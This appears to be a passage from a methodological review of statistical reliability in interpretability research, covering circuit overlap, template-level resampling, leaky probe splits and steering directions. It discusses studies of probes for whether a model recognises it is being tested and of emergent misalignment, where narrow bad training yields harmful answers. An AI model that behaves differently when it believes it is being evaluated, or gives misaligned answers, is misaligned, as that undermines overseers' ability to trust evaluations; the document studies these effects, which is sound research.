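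Wu and colleagues separated item-level variation from template-level variation. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, without repeating prompts within a set, and compared the resulting circuits separately for each template. Their attribution method, CEAP, follows the actual change in an edge's signal between the corrupted and clean prompts instead of giving every step equal weight. Its circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG. Any improvement applies to new prompts from a known template and does not reduce the variation between templates.

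### Interpreting the overlap between circuits

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the average overlap between circuits found from bootstrapped data. Circuit size affects how to interpret that number. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. But many circuits in the study have fewer than 30 edges, so replacing even one or two can change the overlap substantially. Replacing one edge in a circuit of seven gives an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, and replacing two in a circuit of 20 gives 18/22, or 0.82.

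For the agreement task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG selected the same single edge every time, giving an overlap of 1.00. A variant of the method found a 21-edge circuit that did not include this edge and had nearly the same error (0.05 compared with 0.06). The overlap therefore shows that one procedure is repeatable, not that the model has only one circuit for the task.

A circuit can also be stable across datasets without matching the full model's behavior. For agreement in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits found on new datasets had an average overlap of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts. An overlap score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of faithfulness and the overlap expected by chance at that circuit size. High overlap between circuits found on resampled prompts also provides no evidence about new templates.

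### An edge whose sign depends on the template

Suppose that an edge has an average score of +0.30 in 12 templates and −0.60 in the other three. Within each template, the scores of single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the dataset has 1,000 prompts, about 67 per template. The overall average is

$$\frac{12 \times 0.30 - 3 \times 0.60}{15} = 0.12$$

The pooled variance is the variance between templates, 0.130, plus the variance within them, 0.04. Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error of √(0.170/1000) = 0.013. The template averages have a standard deviation of 0.37, so the template-level standard error is 0.37/√15 = 0.096. With 14 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.14:

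| | By prompts | By templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.096 |
| 95% interval | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.21 |
| Resamples in which the edge passes a threshold of 0.1 | 94% | 67% |

The interval computed over prompts is well above zero, but the interval computed over templates includes zero, running from −0.09 to 0.33. The intraclass correlation is about 0.78, so the 1,000 prompts carry as much information about this edge's average as 19 independent prompts would.

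The last row gives how often the edge would enter a circuit that keeps every edge whose average exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. When whole templates are redrawn, each additional negative template lowers the average by 0.06. The edge passes with a positive average if the draw contains three or fewer negative templates, which happens in 65% of draws. It passes with a negative average if the draw contains seven or more, which happens in another 2%.

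An edge can be important even if its interval includes zero. This edge's score is far from zero in every template, and no template has a score near 0.12. A researcher should look for what the three negative templates have in common. If they all put the names in the same order, for example, the edge needs a separate estimate for each order.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 had both positive and negative scores across ten samples, as did 6.5% of edges for a multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5. Some of these edges may change sign only because their scores are close to zero. Averaging the scores separately for each template would show whether the sign depends on the wording.

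### Resampling and testing a whole circuit

The calculation for one edge extends to a full circuit:

1. Average each edge's scores within each template. For 15 templates and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this gives a table of about 487,000 numbers.
2. Draw 15 templates with replacement, average their rows in the table, and apply the usual selection rule to get a circuit.
3. Repeat step 2 several thousand times, and record how often each edge is selected.
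4. Separately, leave out one template, find a circuit from the other 14, and measure its faithfulness on the one left out. Do this for every template.

Steps 2 and 3 need no further runs of the model when the method averages scores over prompts, as EAP and EAP-IG do. Methods that search for a circuit by removing edges one at a time, or by training a mask over the edges, must repeat the whole search for each draw.

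Researchers already count how often each edge is selected, but over other sources of variation. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the analyst's choice of settings. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeats the search in image models and calls an edge stable if it is selected more than 90% of the time, borderline from 50% to 90%, and unstable below 50%. By these categories, the edge in the example is stable when the prompts are resampled but borderline when the templates are.

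Leaving out one template at a time is a poor way to count how often an edge is selected. In the example, the average is 0.17 without one of the negative templates and 0.11 without one of the positive ones, so the edge passes the threshold all 15 times. Any two of the 15 circuits come from sets that share 13 templates, so they look more alike than circuits from new templates would. The left-out template is still useful for testing a circuit's faithfulness, because it wasn't used to choose the edges.

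To isolate the effect of the template, the researcher should also measure faithfulness on unused prompts from the 14 templates used to find the circuit. If faithfulness is 0.90 on those prompts and 0.60 on the left-out template, the new wording probably accounts for most of the drop. The researcher should leave out near-duplicate templates together, or the test will be too easy.

Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can take extreme values when the full model shows little of the behaviour. If the model's logit difference changes by 4.0 between corrupted and clean prompts and the circuit's changes by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. If the model's changes by only 0.2, the same shortfall of 0.2 gives a faithfulness of zero. Wu and colleagues found that very poor scores on single prompts often arise this way rather than from a defective circuit. It is better to average the numerator and denominator over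 a template's prompts before dividing, and to report the full model's change alongside the result.

Wu and colleagues also argue that nobody can reliably predict the effect of steering a task circuit on unseen templates, because the full set of templates can't be listed. This is true for any particular template, but researchers can still use left-out templates to estimate how often a circuit fails. If a circuit were faithful on all 15 left-out templates, and these were independent draws, the true share of templates on which it fails could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). With 100 templates and no failures, the limit would be 3%.

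A literature search found no study that resamples whole templates to put intervals on a circuit's edges, or that repeats circuit discovery with one template left out each time. Rai and colleagues come close to step 4 by testing circuits on other variants of a task, but they find each circuit using a single variant. Dahiya and Blondin resampled templates, but only for the effect of a few chosen attention heads. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) covers one model and one task, and includes the prompt variant, ablation method and size threshold among eight choices that can alter a circuit.

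### Holding out name pairs but not templates

A held-out test set protects only against reusing what the researcher held out. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026) tested whether the published IOI circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes as well as its correct answers. GPT-2 chose the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 test prompts, and the circuit made the same mistake on only 14.2% of those 225. The researchers then added 63 combinations of attention head and position to the circuit. This raised the figure to 75.1%, while agreement on the prompts GPT-2 answered correctly fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

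To choose the additions, they split 60,000 prompts by pair of names, so no pair appeared in both the training and the validation data. All the prompts come from the same 15 sentence forms in both name orders, and the paper does not mention holding out any of these forms. The test therefore probably covers new prompts from familiar templates.

This matters here because many candidate positions were fixed distances from the end of the prompt. The word three places from the end might be a verb in one template and an object in another, so a rule that works for the original sentences may pick the wrong word in new ones.

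Zhang and colleagues compute their intervals for agreement by resampling prompts. If the 225 errors were independent, the extended circuit's 75.1% would have a margin of about six points. If the errors were spread evenly over 15 templates with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about 13 points. Even then, the extended circuit would clearly beat the random extensions of similar structure, which reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. The main comparison is therefore likely to hold for similar templates, but only a test on left-out sentence forms could show whether the 63 additions work on other forms.

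### Why random splits flatter probes

To train a probe, a researcher records a model's activations on labelled prompts, such as true and false statements, and fits a classifier to them. The researcher usually then measures the probe's accuracy on a random fifth of the prompts, held out from training. With 67 prompts per template, about 54 from each template go into the training set and 13 into the test set, so every template in the test set also appears dozens of times in training.

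Suppose that in about half of the templates 90% of the statements are true, and in the rest 90% are false. A probe that recognises only the template and predicts its more common label will score 90% on a random test set. On a template left out of training, it hasn't learned which label is more common, so its expected accuracy is about 50%. Balancing the labels within each template removes this shortcut, but the probe may still rely on a cue that indicates truth only in the training templates.

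Leakage can also push accuracy down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found this in a dataset where every question appears in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe then tended to give the test version the training version's label, and its accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%. Researchers often use held-out accuracy to choose which layer to probe, so a leaky split can also lead them to the wrong layer.

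The remedy is to assign whole templates to either the training set or the test set, and to choose the layer and other settings using only the training templates. Translations and paraphrases of a prompt should be in the same set as the original. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) follows this approach for part of its data. It leaves out each of eight scenario types in turn and analyses the Chinese and English versions separately, so a probe can't train on a translation of a test prompt.

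In *Latent Undertow* (2026), the spread in probe accuracy depended heavily on how the data were split. The paper trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Accuracy varied between left-out datasets with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30. Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, the standard deviation between folds was about 0.01. An analyst who judged the probes' reliability from the cross-validation figure would expect almost the same accuracy on a new dataset, but it could be very high or too low to be useful.

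Part of that spread comes from the fixed decision threshold. Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both classes. On a dataset with one class, a general shift in the probe's scores can make nearly every answer right or nearly every answer wrong. One probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, averaged 0.84 within the datasets with both classes but fell to 0.75 when their scores were pooled. It fell because a score that indicated a positive example in one dataset could indicate a negative one in another.

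Whole datasets differ more than templates for one task do, so a template-level test would probably show a smaller spread. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) ran such a test, though on a network that writes explanations rather than a probe. Each of 12 kinds of input had four templates, and the network trained on three and was tested on the fourth. The share of sound explanations fell from 90.0% with familiar templates to 82.4% with new ones, and the drop ranged from 3 to 11 percentage points across the kinds of input.

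### Directions that follow the wording

Researchers compute many probes and steering vectors by averaging a model's activations on prompts with some property and subtracting the average on contrasting prompts. They can use the resulting direction as a probe, by measuring how far an activation lies along it, or as a steering vector, by adding it to the activations. Since 2023, researchers have used such directions to study truthfulness and refusal and to steer models.

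Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much a probe direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to find it. The direction was meant to capture whether a model treats a prompt as a test of its behaviour or as ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and put the same task text into all twelve. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 directions for each of ten small models.

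Directions from the same pair of framings but separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Resampling the task texts would have given an error bar near zero, even though another reasonable choice of wording would have produced a very different direction.

The two halves agree almost perfectly partly because of the design. The task text is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so most of its influence cancels out, and a single text is enough to recover the direction almost exactly. In another group's published prompts, where the surface wording varied from item to item, a direction from one item had a similarity of only 0.14, but the two halves agreed at 0.93, so averaging over varied items can reduce the dependence on any one wording. If directions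 from any two wordings had a similarity of 0.37 and equal length, averages over two separate sets of 15 wordings would have a similarity of about 0.90.

The choice of wording also changed whether awareness of being tested appeared to increase with model size. Two earlier studies by other researchers had used such probes to examine this question and reached opposite answers. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 test and ordinary prompts, then correlated the scores with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. For one framing of the test prompts, changing the framing of ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Of the 36 pairs of framings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Correlations from only four models can easily be extreme, but each pair's trend was similar when Noël split the scoring prompts in half, so noise in those prompts does not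 fully explain the differences between pairs.

A generalizability study of the same scores attributed only 0.8% of the variance to differences between models. With one wording and one set of items, the generalizability coefficient is 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. The order of the models changed with the framing, so adding items only gives a more precise estimate of an order that doesn't hold across framings.

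The low coefficients are partly due to the models, whose average scores over all 36 pairs differ by only 0.023 in AUC. A set of models that differed more would give higher coefficients with the same wordings. Noël also designed the framings to be varied, although the results of both published studies fall within the range these framings produced. The 36 pairs combine only six framings on each side, so they are not independent wordings. Treating them as independent would raise the coefficient for the full design from 0.26 to 0.63.

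There is less evidence about whether a change in a steering vector's direction changes its effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits and twice redrew the examples behind them. The circuits overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The vectors were more alike, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and steering worked about equally well each time. Averaging over many components makes the vector less sensitive to which edges are in the circuit. But both draws came from the same pool of examples, and Noël's results show that a direction can be very stable across such draws and still depend heavily on wording.

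### Counting prompts when testing a steering direction

A steering study uses prompts twice, first to produce the direction and then to test its effect. It can use many wordings for one purpose and few for the other, and each set of wordings adds its own uncertainty.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, also makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf compared activations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when the instructions described the speaker as reckless and when they described the same speaker as careful. The comparison used 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subject areas, and the resulting sets of directions overlapped across all four areas far more than random ones would.

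Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

To test such effects, Nadaf sampled many answers to each prompt, and a judge model scored them. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so Nadaf treats each distinct prompt, together with its paraphrases, as one unit:

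| Experiment | Judged answers | Distinct prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the first training step | 5,200 | 8 |
| Removing or adding the directions | 2,100 | 83 |
| Training on one or several subject areas | 670 | 52 |

The main result holds whether prompts or individual answers are treated as the independent unit. The interval for the 27.7% rate is 21.3% to 34.6% by prompt, compared with about 25.8% to 29.6% if all 2,100 answers were independent. After the removal, none of the answers to the 83 prompts were misaligned. However, eight of the prompts account for 57% of the answers, because they supplied 50 answers each per training run and the others supplied four each.

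The choice of unit matters more for the 670 answers. A model trained on bad advice in four subject areas gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, while models trained on a single area averaged 15.4%. Treating the 670 answers as independent gives an interval of about 23.5% to 30.3% for the four-area model, well above 15.4%. Nadaf's interval, based on the 52 prompts, runs from 16.7% to 40.2%, so its lower end is only just above 15.4%. Using the number of prompts is cautious because it ignores the extra information from sampling several answers per prompt, but the individual answers needed for a cluster bootstrap had not been saved. Even with the wider interval, the four-area model is clearly worse than one trained on harmless examples, which gave misaligned answers 1% of the time.

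Nadaf initially used the wrong unit of analysis in one experiment, which tested whether deleting a related direction from the model's weights reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than its ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf treated 195 rows from 75 prompts, and 120 rows from 24 items, as independent, and found no significant difference. The interval was narrow enough to rule out any effect above a size chosen in advance. When the analysis is redone by prompt, the difference is still not significant, but the interval is too wide to rule out an effect of that size.
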